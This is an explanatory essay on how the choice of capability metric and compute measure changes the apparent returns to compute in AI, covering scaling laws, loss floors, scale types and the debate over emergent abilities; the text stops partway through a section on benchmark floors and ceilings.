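# How the choice of capability metric changes the apparent returns to compute

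## Returns to compute and the units of capability

Current AI models are neural networks, programs with billions of adjustable numbers that a computer tunes by processing enormous amounts of text and other data. Researchers use "compute" to mean the number of arithmetic operations this tuning requires. Developers of the leading language models have increased compute about fivefold a year since 2020, or roughly 10,000-fold in total, according to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research group Epoch AI updated in November 2026.

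The returns to compute are how much a chosen measure of capability rises when compute rises by a given amount or factor. They matter to investors and to people trying to forecast AI or judge whether AI systems that improve AI would set off a runaway process. But progress across the same set of models can appear to slow down on one measure and accelerate on another.

Training compute goes into making a model. Inference compute goes into running it, and rises when a model works longer on an answer. Effective compute adjusts for better methods, which Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains roughly as follows. If a new algorithm or cleaner data lets a developer reach an old level of capability with a tenth of the operations, the efficiency gain is ten, and a model trained on 10²⁴ operations with the new method counts as if it had used 10²⁵ with the old one. The essay's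 best guess is that methods improve about tenfold a year, but the figure is very uncertain, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. The gain may also vary with scale. In one set of experiments the essay cites, the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design at 10¹⁵ operations, and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶.

### Bostrom's relation and its missing unit

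The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the question of returns a compact form in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book that asks, among other things, how long a machine of human-level intelligence would take to become vastly more intelligent. Bostrom's relation is:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is design effort weighted by its quality. Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* describes recalcitrance as the amount of that effort needed to add one unit of intelligence at the current margin, so high recalcitrance means poor returns. Bostrom judged that recalcitrance rises steeply for attempts to improve human minds through diet and public health, is high for organisations, and could be low for hardware, since a project can buy more. *Superintelligence 6*, a 2014 reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, lists these judgements and calls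 the equation relating the two quantities "true by definition". That seems right, and it means that any empirical claim made with the equation depends on the value of recalcitrance.

Recalcitrance is effort per unit of intelligence, but *Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2017) points out that Bostrom provided no units for intelligence, optimization power or recalcitrance. A commenter under the reading guide illustrated the difficulty by asking whether a more powerful computer is twice as smart because it extracts twice as many square roots in the same time, or smarter by some constant because it can forecast the weather a few days further ahead.

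The choice of unit can determine whether a model shows an intelligence explosion. Benthall lets optimization power rise linearly with intelligence, as it might when a system works on its own improvement. With constant recalcitrance, intelligence then grows exponentially. If recalcitrance also rises linearly with intelligence, intelligence grows at a constant rate and there is no explosion. Benthall means this as a possibility about the world, for instance that the easy discoveries run out first, and it may well be true. But a change of unit can produce the same effect without any change in the world.

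In the simplest case, optimization power equals intelligence *I* and recalcitrance is 1, so d*I*/d*t* = *I* and intelligence grows exponentially. If we measure the same machine by *J* = ln *I* instead, then d*J*/d*t* = 1 and *J* grows linearly. Optimization power is still *I*, which equals e^*J*. Recalcitrance is optimization power divided by the rate of improvement, so it is now e^*J* too and grows exponentially with *J*. In general, if *J* = *f*(*I*) for a smoothly increasing function *f* with slope *f*′, recalcitrance on the new scale is the old recalcitrance divided by *f*′(*I*). Two people describing the same laboratory in the same year can therefore disagree, with one reporting that AI is no harder to improve than before and the other that each step is exponentially harder than the last, only because they measure intelligence on different scales.

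### Three shapes of returns

Claims about returns usually describe one of three curves. In the table, each curve starts at a score of 10 for one unit of compute, which then quadruples twice.

| Compute | Logarithmic returns | Power-law returns | Exponential returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| 16 | 30 | 40 | 327,680 |

Under logarithmic returns, multiplying compute by a fixed factor adds a fixed amount to the score. In the table, every quadrupling adds 10. Under a power law, multiplying compute by a fixed factor multiplies the score by a fixed factor. The table uses an exponent of 0.5, so the score follows the square root of compute and doubles with every quadrupling. Under exponential returns, each added unit of compute doubles the score, which almost immediately becomes implausibly large. People often use "exponential" for slower growth, such as a score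 that doubles whenever compute rises tenfold, which is a power law with an exponent of about 0.3. The logarithmic and power-law columns agree exactly over the first quadrupling, so the two can be hard to tell apart from a short run of data.

Economists summarise such curves by their elasticity, the percentage change in output for a one per cent change in input. Returns diminish when the elasticity is below 1 and increase when it is above 1. A power law's elasticity is its exponent, so the middle column has an elasticity of 0.5 in every row. The logarithmic column's elasticity falls from 0.72 in the first row to 0.24 in the last, while the exponential column's rises from 0.69 to 11.

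Elasticity is a ratio of percentage changes, which are meaningful only on a scale whose zero isn't arbitrary. Adding 100 points to every score in the power-law column lowers the elasticity in the first row from 0.5 to under 0.05. Squaring the original scores gives 100, 400 and 1,600, with an elasticity of exactly 1. Cubing them raises the elasticity to 1.5, which turns diminishing returns into increasing ones without any change to the models.

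In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) found that exponential increases in computing power went with linear improvements in chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration. Ten times the compute made three-day forecasts about a third of a degree more accurate and raised protein predictions by 6.7 points on a 100-point scale. The data fitted this logarithmic relationship rather than the paper's starting point, the power law that economic theory normally assumes, in which output is a product of labour, capital and computing power, each raised to an exponent between 0 and 1.

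Thorstad uses this evidence to argue that intelligence grows more slowly than hardware. The best circuits held 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence were proportional to hardware, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years, and Thorstad reasonably asks anyone who believes that to explain what they mean by intelligence. But a steady gain in degrees of forecast accuracy shows a steady gain in intelligence only if each degree represents the same amount of intelligence, and that assumption also needs an argument.

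### Progress per year and progress per unit of compute

Much of the talk about AI "slowing" or "taking off" is about progress over time, whereas returns to compute are about progress as compute increases. The two can follow differently shaped curves because compute has itself grown exponentially. Suppose compute grows fivefold a year and capability follows the square-root law above. Each additional operation then adds less capability than the one before, so the curve flattens when plotted against compute. But capability still grows by a factor of 2.24 every year, so the curve steepens when plotted against time. The logarithmic column flattens even more against compute, but rises in a straight line against time, at 11.6 points a year.

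Thompson and colleagues derive this in general. If computing power grows as e^(*vt*) and output depends on it with exponent *γ*, then it contributes a factor of e^(*γvt*) to output, which grows exponentially for any positive *γ*, however small. Diminishing returns are therefore compatible with rapid and even accelerating progress, provided someone keeps paying for the compute. They worried more about the converse. Once compute stops getting cheaper, each further improvement costs more because it needs more compute, and yearly progress can slow even if the underlying returns don't change.

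Real figures are harder to interpret because methods improve while compute grows. The Epoch Capabilities Index, a single scale that merges many tests, offers a rough illustration. Epoch AI reports that the index's frontier has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem before answering) appeared in September 2024, against 6 points a year for models without that training. If the fivefold yearly growth in training compute accounts for all 14 points, a tenfold increase in compute adds 20 points. *Effective* compute also counts improvement in methods, which Epoch AI guesses is tenfold a year. On that measure, a tenfold increase adds only 8 points, or between 6 and 14 across the 80% interval for the guess. The choice of compute measure can therefore change the returns by a factor of two or three, even when the capability metric stays the same.

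### What kind of scale is capability on?

In the 1930s a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science spent seven years considering whether human sensation can be measured, and could not agree on what measurement meant. To resolve the disagreement, the psychologist S. S. Stevens (1946) proposed in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* classifying scales by how far their numbers can be altered and still serve their purpose.

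An ordinal scale ranks things without measuring the differences between them. Stevens's example is the hardness of minerals, where a higher number means only that a mineral is harder. Any relabelling that keeps the order, called a monotone transformation, therefore works equally well.

On an interval scale, equal differences between values represent equal differences in the quantity measured. Celsius is an interval scale, so the step from 10° to 20° is as large as the step from 20° to 30°. The two steps remain equal in Fahrenheit because the conversion only multiplies by a constant and adds another. But 20°C is not twice as hot as 10°C, because the zero is a convention. The Kelvin scale starts from absolute zero, which makes it a ratio scale, so one temperature in kelvins can meaningfully be twice another. Under Stevens's test, a scale that still serves its purpose after someone squares all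 its values is not even an interval scale.

Exam marks show how easily one kind of scale can be mistaken for another. Marks are a ratio scale for the number of correct answers, so 60 is twice 30, but they are at best an ordinal scale for how much mathematics a pupil knows. Replacing twenty middling questions with twenty very hard ones may change every gap between pupils' marks without changing the pupils' order. Stevens described intelligence tests similarly, as ordinal scales meant to approximate interval scales.

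AI benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions for models, have the same problem. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses the example of FrontierMath, a set of 300 hard mathematics problems. A gain of 20 percentage points means 60 more solved problems, but the same gain could come from a large improvement in mathematical ability or from a single new skill that 60 similar problems all required. The essay concludes that such scores can loosely rank models and mark milestones, but that the slope of a benchmark curve, or a bend in it, gives very little information about the pace of progress.

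Progress is slowing if the latest gain in capability is smaller than the previous one over an equal stretch of time or compute, and accelerating if it is larger. Comparing gains this way requires a point to represent the same amount of capability everywhere on the scale.

| Scale | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D | Apparent trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x* | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | accelerating |
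| log₂(*x*/10) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | steady |
| 100 − 1,000/*x* | 0 | 50 | 75 | 87.5 | slowing |

Each row is a monotone transformation of the others, so they all rank the models identically. The bottom row could be mistaken for scores on a benchmark that is nearing its ceiling. If we relabel *x* as *y* = *f*(*x*), the acceleration of *y* is *f*′(*x*) times the acceleration of *x*, plus *f*″(*x*) times the square of the speed of *x*. If *f* curves enough, the second term can outweigh the first and flip the sign of the acceleration. Any record that only rises can be relabelled to make it a straight line.

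"Accelerating" is ambiguous even on a fixed scale. Thorstad distinguishes absolute growth, where going from 1 to 2 is equivalent to going from 2 to 3, from relative growth, where it is equivalent to going from 2 to 4. The top row accelerates in absolute terms, but its relative growth is constant at 100% a year. Relative growth is only meaningful on a ratio scale.

In *Three Observations*, a short essay of February 2025, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman wrote that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, and that the economic value of intelligence rises faster than exponentially. These claims are consistent. An exponential of a logarithm is a power law, so value must eventually grow faster than any power law in resources, and its elasticity with respect to resources must at some point exceed 1. If both claims hold, the same spending brings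 diminishing returns in intelligence and, eventually, increasing returns in money.

Some facts stay the same under any relabelling of the capability scale. Model C still beats model B, and a model that first passed some threshold in March still passed it in March. The compute that an old method needs to match a new one also stays the same, because matching depends only on the two scores being equal. In this respect, effective compute is more robust than most of the scores it helps to explain. Whether any measure of capability should count as the true interval scale is still disputed.

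Researchers measure the same models in several units. Log-loss measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Benchmark accuracy is the share of answers that are correct, and error rate is the share of failures, which matters most in long tasks where one mistake can ruin the result. Elo ratings, borrowed from chess, are calculated from head-to-head contests, and capability indices from a statistical model fitted to many benchmarks at once. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Economic value is measured in money. AI research productivity is how much an AI system speeds up the development of better AI. Bostrom's feedback would depend on it, and it is the least settled of these measures.

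## Log-loss: a regular curve with small exponents

Developers first train a language model to predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model gives every possible next token a probability. Log-loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. If the text is "The capital of France is Paris", a model that gave "Paris" a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.11 on that word. The loss is 0.69 at a probability of 0.5 and 4.61 at 0.01. These figures use natural logarithms, so they are in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

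Researchers average this over many tokens that the model didn't see in training. An average of 6 nats means that the model typically (as a geometric mean) gave the right token a probability of about 1 in 400, and 3 nats means about 1 in 20. The average can't fall to zero, because text isn't fully predictable. For example, nobody can be certain which name follows "Yesterday I had lunch with".

### The Kaplan and Hoffmann laws

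Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained Transformers on web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The models ranged from 768 parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) to 1.5 billion. Log-loss fell as a power law in the number of parameters, the amount of data and the amount of compute, as long as the other two were not limiting performance. The exponents were 0.076 for parameters, 0.095 for data and 0.050 for optimally allocated compute. The compute trend held over eight orders of magnitude, but because the exponent is small, doubling the compute lowers the loss by only 3.4%.

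Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of up to 16 billion parameters and fitted a different formula:

*L* = 1.69 + 406.4/*N*^0.34 + 410.7/*D*^0.28

Here *L* is the loss, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. The constant, 1.69 nats, estimates the irreducible loss, which even a perfect predictor would have. The other two terms are the loss added by having a finite model and finite data, and together they make up the reducible loss.

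The two groups also disagreed about how to allocate compute. Kaplan and colleagues advised putting most of any increase into larger models, while Hoffmann and colleagues found that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion. Hoffmann's group tested this by training Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, with the same compute as the 280-billion-parameter Gopher but four times the data, and Chinchilla performed clearly better.

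Later work has largely settled that dispute in Hoffmann's favour. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, analysed over 900 training runs and traced the gap to three flaws in the earlier study. It ignored the compute used by the network's last layer, raised the learning rate too slowly for small models, and did not tune training settings to each model's size. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) also confirmed the advice on dividing compute. The floor and the exponent, the numbers that matter for returns to compute, are much less settled.

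### A million times the compute

In *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay for the research group Forethought, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that the scaling laws are evidence of poor returns. Ord defines accuracy as the reciprocal of the loss, so halving the loss doubles the accuracy. With an exponent of 0.050, compute must rise as the 20th power of accuracy, so halving the loss takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much compute. The original graph does show the loss falling from 6 to 3 over roughly that range of compute. Ord points out that the straight lines on such graphs make it hard to see how poor the returns are, because both axes are logarithmic and the plotting software stretches them to fill the frame.

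Ord's arithmetic is right, and each further reduction in loss does require far more compute than the last. The size of the number is more questionable, because it depends on treating the reciprocal of the loss as the quantity of interest. Over the same fall from 6 to 3 nats, the typical probability of the right token rises twentyfold. By that measure, a million times the compute yields a gain of a factor of 20 rather than 2, though returns still diminish steeply.

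The reciprocal also measures loss relative to zero, which no model can reach. Kaplan and colleagues wrote that their trends must eventually level off, and suggested that the distance from the floor would be a more meaningful measure, by which even a small decrease in loss might represent a large qualitative gain. They guessed, very roughly, that the floor might be around 1.7 nats.

### Subtracting the floor

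Hoffmann's formula makes it possible to work out the returns on that measure. Training compute is roughly 6*ND*, so on a fixed budget a larger model must see fewer tokens. The best split keeps the two penalty terms shrinking at the same rate. If *N* grows as *C*^*a*, where *C* is compute, then *D* grows as *C*^(1−*a*), and the terms shrink with exponents of 0.34*a* and 0.28(1 − *a*). These are equal when *a* = 0.28/(0.34 + 0.28), or about 0.45. The reducible loss therefore falls with compute at an exponent of

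(0.34 × 0.28)/(0.34 + 0.28) ≈ 0.154

Halving it takes about 90 times the compute (2^(1/0.154)). *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) gives the same figure.

The floor explains only part of the drop from a million to 90, since the two numbers come from different experiments. In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) made three changes to Hoffmann's curve so that it resembled the earlier study. They left out the parameters that store the vocabulary, restricted the curve to small models and fitted a power law without a floor. Together, these changes lowered the exponent to between 0.066 and 0.069, close to the 0.057 that Kaplan and colleagues had reported for compute before adjusting for batch size.

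But the choice of zero point can produce the same gap on a single curve. The table uses only Hoffmann's formula, with compute split optimally between model size and training data.

| Starting loss | Compute to halve total loss | Compute to halve reducible loss |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | 2,300 times | 90 times |
| 4.0 | 480,000 times | 90 times |
| 3.9 | 1.1 million times | 90 times |
| 3.0 | impossible | 90 times |

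Halving the total loss from 3.9 to 1.95 nats takes 1.1 million times as much compute, while halving only the reducible part from the same starting point takes 90 times as much. Both figures come from the same models, data and curve, and they differ only because total loss is measured from zero and reducible loss from the irreducible floor. No amount of compute can halve a total loss of 3.0 nats, because 1.5 is below that floor.

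The Chinchilla curve bends slightly on a log-log plot, which is the shape a floor in the loss produces. Subtracting the floor makes the line straight, with a steeper slope than Kaplan's. Ord thinks the Chinchilla results make scaling look worse, because the bend means that compute must grow faster than any power of accuracy. That is correct for total loss, but not for the loss above the floor.

### How well anyone knows the floor

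A later refit lowers the compute needed to halve the reducible loss from 90 times to about 49 times. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart, and fitted the formula again. They found a floor of 1.82 and exponents of 0.348 for parameters and 0.366 for data, which give a compute exponent of 0.178. The original fit was off because the fitting program stopped too early. Hoffmann and colleagues also rounded the data exponent from 0.285 to 0.28, which inflates the data penalty by about 13% for a typical dataset.

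The shift in the floor from 1.69 to 1.82 matters because large models have little reducible loss left. With Chinchilla's size and data, the original formula (unrounded) gives about 0.23 nats of reducible loss and the refit gives about 0.16. The refit's estimate is almost a third lower, even though both formulas were fitted to largely the same data.

Subtracting a floor doesn't always bring the factor below a hundred. Porian and colleagues, using other text and carefully tuned settings, found an exponent of about 0.1, which means roughly 1,000 times the compute for each halving. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*, a 2026 paper, fitted the same training runs with and without a floor. The exponent was 0.044 without a floor and 0.065 with one, so a halving takes about 7 million times the compute in the first case and 43,000 times in the second. Measuring loss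 from the floor instead of from zero again changes the answer by a factor of more than a hundred, but even the lower figure is discouraging.

The same paper found that a single exponent describes its data poorly. The loss fell with an exponent of about 0.115 at small scale and 0.032 at large scale. Returns may really worsen as models grow, but the drop could also be partly due to an error in the estimated loss floor. If a fit sets the floor too low, the fitted exponent will shrink as the loss approaches the true floor.

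More data of the usual kind may not resolve this. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) compared independent fits, each based on 128 runs of small models, and found that they agreed well near the data but gave very different floors. Such estimates become reliable only once the curve has begun to flatten. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) adds that errors in the floor and the slope are linked, so a mistake in one carries over into the other. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that Hoffmann's formula fits its own data well but predicts larger runs less accurately the further one extrapolates. The laws may predict the next model's loss well, but they are unreliable for the last few tenths of a nat above the floor.

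### Better algorithms and the exponent

Ord also argues that better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given loss by some factor each year (about three, on the estimate the essay uses) but do not change the exponent. If so, each halving of the loss still multiplies the required compute by the same factor as before.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training Transformers and LSTMs, older networks that read text in order while updating a running memory. Both had between 1.6 million and about 30 million parameters. After subtracting a floor of 1.9 nats from the loss, the researchers found an exponent of 0.067 for the LSTMs and 0.093 for modern Transformers. At these exponents, halving the loss above that floor takes about 31,000 times the compute with an LSTM and 1,700 times with a Transformer. The steeper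 exponent means that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale, as in the experiments that Epoch AI's essay cited.

Most other improvements behaved as Ord described. When Gundlach and colleagues removed four refinements that came after 2017, the Transformer's exponent fell only from 0.093 to 0.089. Changing the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the parameters during training, also had little effect on the exponent. So algorithmic progress can change the exponent, but the evidence comes mainly from one change of architecture, which accounts for 72% of the efficiency gains, measured logarithmically, that the researchers could reconstruct up to 2023.

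These experiments used tiny models, and the extrapolation to large ones is fragile. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total efficiency gain of 3,360-fold by 2023. Changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, while holding the measured losses at 10¹⁶ operations fixed, gives estimates from 485-fold to almost 36,000-fold. Better-tuned LSTMs might also have scaled better, since researchers have spent far more effort tuning Transformers.

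If exponents do differ, effective compute is a less reliable measure than it first appears, because the compute a new method saves depends on both the scale and the method it is compared with. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large "mixture-of-experts" Transformers, which run only part of the network for each token. The efficiency of the series rises by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but stays constant at a factor of two relative to ordinary Transformers.

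### What a nat is worth

Log-loss is arguably closer to a real scale than most measures. A model with an average loss of 2 nats per token can, in principle, compress text to 2 nats per token, and the reducible loss is how much longer that code is than the best possible one. In Stevens's terms, reducible loss is a ratio scale, so halving it means halving the wasted code length. Log-loss is also continuous, so it registers small improvements long before a model can answer a whole question correctly. It also reflects more than performance on one dataset. When Kaplan and colleagues tested their models on books and Wikipedia, the loss fell in parallel with the loss on the kind of text they had trained on.

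According to *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025), it is still unclear why log-loss, also called cross-entropy, follows a power law. Without an explanation, it is hard to know when the pattern will stop. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of over 50 papers on scaling laws, found that differences in training and curve fitting can lead to significantly different conclusions.

The more serious problem is that equal drops in loss need not mean equal gains in ability, even though loss is a ratio scale for compression. The average gives a nat the same weight whether it comes from a comma or from a crucial step in a proof. Kaplan and colleagues compared the smooth fall in loss to economic growth, which is also smooth in aggregate and shows nothing about the particular inventions behind it. Researchers have to fit another curve to get from loss to test scores, and no general rule converts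 loss to usefulness.

Even people who agree on the floor can disagree about what counts as a large gap. Fogelson and colleagues compare two developers, one whose compute grows faster than the other's. Both developers' losses approach the floor, so the difference between them eventually shrinks towards zero, and the developer with less compute seems to catch up. But the ratio of their reducible losses keeps growing, so on a logarithmic scale the developer with more compute keeps pulling ahead. Which description is right depends on whether the last hundredth of a nat matters in practice, which log-loss doesn't measure.

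Comparing different companies' models is also difficult. The loss per token depends on how a developer splits text into tokens, and the floor depends on the text, because computer code, news and social media posts are not equally predictable. One company may therefore report a lower loss than another because its corpus is easier to predict or its tokens are shorter.

Finally, log-loss is a poor measure of much of the recent progress. Developers now train models further by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and the training strengthens whatever led to success. This training doesn't aim to predict what a person would have written next, so a model can become much better at mathematics without any fall in its loss on web text. Gundlach and colleagues leave such gains out of their measure, though they cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was equivalent to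 a tenfold increase in the compute for text prediction. Reasoning models also improve by working longer on an answer, which log-loss on existing text doesn't measure.

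## Benchmark accuracy: S-shaped curves and ceilings

Most benchmarks score each answer as right or wrong. Accuracy plotted against the logarithm of compute tends to stay flat, then climb, then level off. This scoring alone can produce the S-shape, even when the model's loss falls at a steady rate.

### From loss to accuracy

Suppose an answer is *T* tokens long and every token has to be right. If *L* is the reducible loss per token, the model gives each correct token a probability of about e^(−*L*). (When a question has only one right answer, the irreducible part of the loss is close to zero.) If success on one token is independent of success on the others, the probabilities multiply:

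accuracy ≈ (e^(−*L*))^*T* = e^(−*LT*)

Fogelson and colleagues combine this formula with the power law for loss to get an S-shaped curve against log compute. The table below uses the exponent from Hoffmann's formula, so every 90-fold increase in compute halves the reducible loss. The starting loss of 0.4 nats is arbitrary.

| Compute | Reducible loss per token | Accuracy on 2-token answers | Accuracy on 20-token answers |
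|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 45% | 0.03% |
| 90 | 0.2 | 67% | 2% |
| 8,100 | 0.1 | 82% | 14% |
| 730,000 | 0.05 | 90% | 37% |
| 66 million | 0.025 | 95% | 61% |
| 5.9 billion | 0.0125 | 98% | 78% |

On short answers, these models' accuracy gains seem to shrink from the start, with successive gains of 22, 15, 9, 5 and 2 percentage points. On long answers, the same models' gains seem to grow and then shrink, at 2, 12, 23, 24 and 17 points.

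At the bottom of the curve, halving the loss raises accuracy from 0.03% to 2%, which is a 55-fold improvement but a gain of only about two percentage points. At the top, the error rate is roughly *LT*, so halving the loss halves the errors, but accuracy rises little because few errors remain.

A longer answer shifts the curve to the right without changing its shape. To reach the same accuracy, an answer ten times as long needs a tenth of the loss per token, which at this exponent takes about 3 million times the compute. The curve is steepest at 37% accuracy, where a tenfold increase in compute adds about 13 percentage points. Real scores often rise much faster than that, probably in part because the loss on a particular kind of question can fall faster than the average loss on web text. Tokens also aren't independent, and a model that checks its work can recover from a wrong step. The formula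 therefore explains the shape of the curve better than it predicts how much compute a given gain in accuracy will take.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022, many researchers took sudden jumps in benchmark accuracy after flat stretches as evidence that large models gain abilities unpredictably. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that it can't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero on short arithmetic problems over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then improved sharply at 2 × 10²² operations. Google's LaMDA models did the same at 10²³. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models trained with about 10²² operations did no better than guessing, while models trained with 3 to 5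 × 10²³ did far better.

Wei's group knew the scoring method might be partly responsible. They also measured log-loss on six of the tasks and found that it improved among small models whose scores were still flat.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) tested predictions based on that suspicion in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They gave two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition problems to the four available GPT-3 models, which ranged from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. Accuracy jumped with model size when they required exact answers, but the improvement was smooth when they scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to change, add or delete to reach the right answer.

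They also wrote many more test questions, and found that even the smallest model beat chance on exact answers. Some of the earlier zeros had come from testing too few questions. In the table above, the weakest model gets about one 20-token answer in 3,000 right, so it would almost certainly score zero on a test of 100 questions.

Schaeffer and colleagues next examined BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks. At most 5 of its 39 preferred metrics showed possible emergence. Two all-or-nothing metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grade, accounted for more than 92% of the emergent abilities in a list compiled by hand. LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared under the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in a model's probabilities. Finally, they deliberately created jumps in the scores of image models that were improving smoothly, for instance by counting a reconstructed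 picture as a success only if its error fell below a cutoff.

These experiments show convincingly that a metric can create a jump, but the jump may still be important. Wei replied in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* (2023) that exact match is often what people care about. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and any partial credit for 37 would be arbitrary. Wei added that nobody had yet been able to use smooth metrics to predict when exact-match scores would rise sharply. Even log-loss had a large kink on one task, transliteration from the phonetic alphabet.

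Other researchers looked for jumps that persist when the metric changes. Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models and plotted their scores against pre-training loss instead of compute (*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, 2024). Performance stayed at chance on MMLU, on a similar Chinese exam and on a set of school mathematics problems until the loss fell to about 2.2 nats, and then climbed. The threshold remained on the two exams when they measured the probability of the correct option, a continuous metric.

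The Brier score was less clear, because it also improved before the threshold. Du and colleagues argue that this need not reflect any gain in ability. On a four-option question, a model that puts all its probability on one option at random has an expected Brier score of 1.5, while one that spreads its probability evenly scores 0.75. A model can therefore halve its score without getting any better at identifying the right answer.

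*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models that had learned addition from different random starting points and tested how well the skill carried over to longer numbers. The results fell into separate clusters even on a continuous measure, the highest loss on any single token. Average performance over many such runs could still rise gradually if more compute makes success more likely.

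*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases of emergence but not all, and that researchers still can't tell which jumps in behaviour reflect a real change inside the model. This is consistent with the 2023 paper, which never claimed that every jump was an artefact. A sudden rise in accuracy as compute grows is therefore poor evidence that progress has accelerated, unless all-or-nothing success is what matters.

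### Predicting accuracy from compute

A smooth metric can still be hard to predict, as multiple-choice tests show. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced each step in calculating a score for five model families on twelve benchmarks. On a test of school science, the log-probability of the correct answer among all possible text had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. When they rescaled the probabilities so that the listed options added up to 1, that share fell to 40%. Marking each answer as right or wrong weakened the relationship further.

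Multiple-choice accuracy is hard to predict because it also depends on the probabilities the model assigns to the wrong options. Suppose extra compute raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.02 to 0.06 but raises that of a wrong answer from 0.01 to 0.07. The model now gets the question wrong, even though the probability of the correct answer has tripled. Predicting the score requires predicting both probabilities, and scaling laws for loss cover only the first. The Brier score has the same problem because it also depends on the wrong options.

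Averages over many questions are more predictable. Fogelson and colleagues describe how Owen (2024) fitted S-curves to BIG-Bench and MMLU scores as a function of compute. In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that the standard power laws for loss could not model task performance accurately, so they first predicted the loss on a task and then converted it into accuracy.

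*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) used models' results on common benchmarks to predict their results on harder ones. The researchers collected 77 models from 21 families and reduced the models' scores to three underlying measures of capability. On four tasks that Wei's group had labelled emergent, they fitted S-curves to the weaker models' results and used the curves to predict the stronger models' results. For two-digit multiplication, the typical (root-mean-square) error was about 10 percentage points, compared with 35 when they predicted from training compute alone. For unscrambling words, the errors were 6 and 11 points. The researchers registered their predictions, which also held up on models released afterwards.

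So these abilities were predictable, but mainly from other test scores. Compute was a worse predictor because model families gain capability from it at different rates. A tenfold increase in compute raised the main capability measure by 0.52 in Meta's Llama-2 family and by 0.13 in OPT, an older Meta family. Some of that fourfold gap may come from the S-curve, since the OPT models had less compute and many were probably closer to its floor.

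*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent attempt to predict accuracy directly from compute. It used about 7,000 models to estimate the score attainable with a given amount of pre-training compute, after the usual further training. "Attainable" here means the 98th percentile, which leaves out a few outliers. An S-curve in log compute fitted well on each of six benchmarks. At 10²⁴ operations, the curves give attainable scores of 83% on a test of following instructions, 54% on the hardest problems in a mathematics collection called MATH, and 42% on graduate-level science questions.

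If a curve fitted to one period still holds in the next, 98% of the newer models should fall below it. On four of the six benchmarks, the share was within two percentage points of 98%. This test is fairly lenient, since even a flat line that ignored compute missed by an average of only 3.6 points across the six benchmarks, compared with 2.2 for the S-curve.

The mathematics curve kept rising. For models of 13 billion parameters, Zhang and colleagues estimate that the attainable score on the hardest MATH problems rose from 3% at the start of their data to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU that depends more on knowledge than MATH does, it rose from 15% to 52%. Newer models of a given size often train on more data, so better methods may not explain the whole rise. But anyone who plots mathematics scores from different years against pre-training compute will overstate the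 effect of that compute, because the gains came partly from other sources, including reinforcement learning, whose compute the axis doesn't include.

### Floors, ceilings and replacement tests

Guessing sets a floor on many test scores. On a four-option exam, that floor is 25%, so a rise from 25% to 30% may be the first sign of real knowledge, but small differences near the floor are mostly noise. Mistakes in the answer key lower the ceiling. If 5% of the official answers are wrong, a perfect model scores about 95%.

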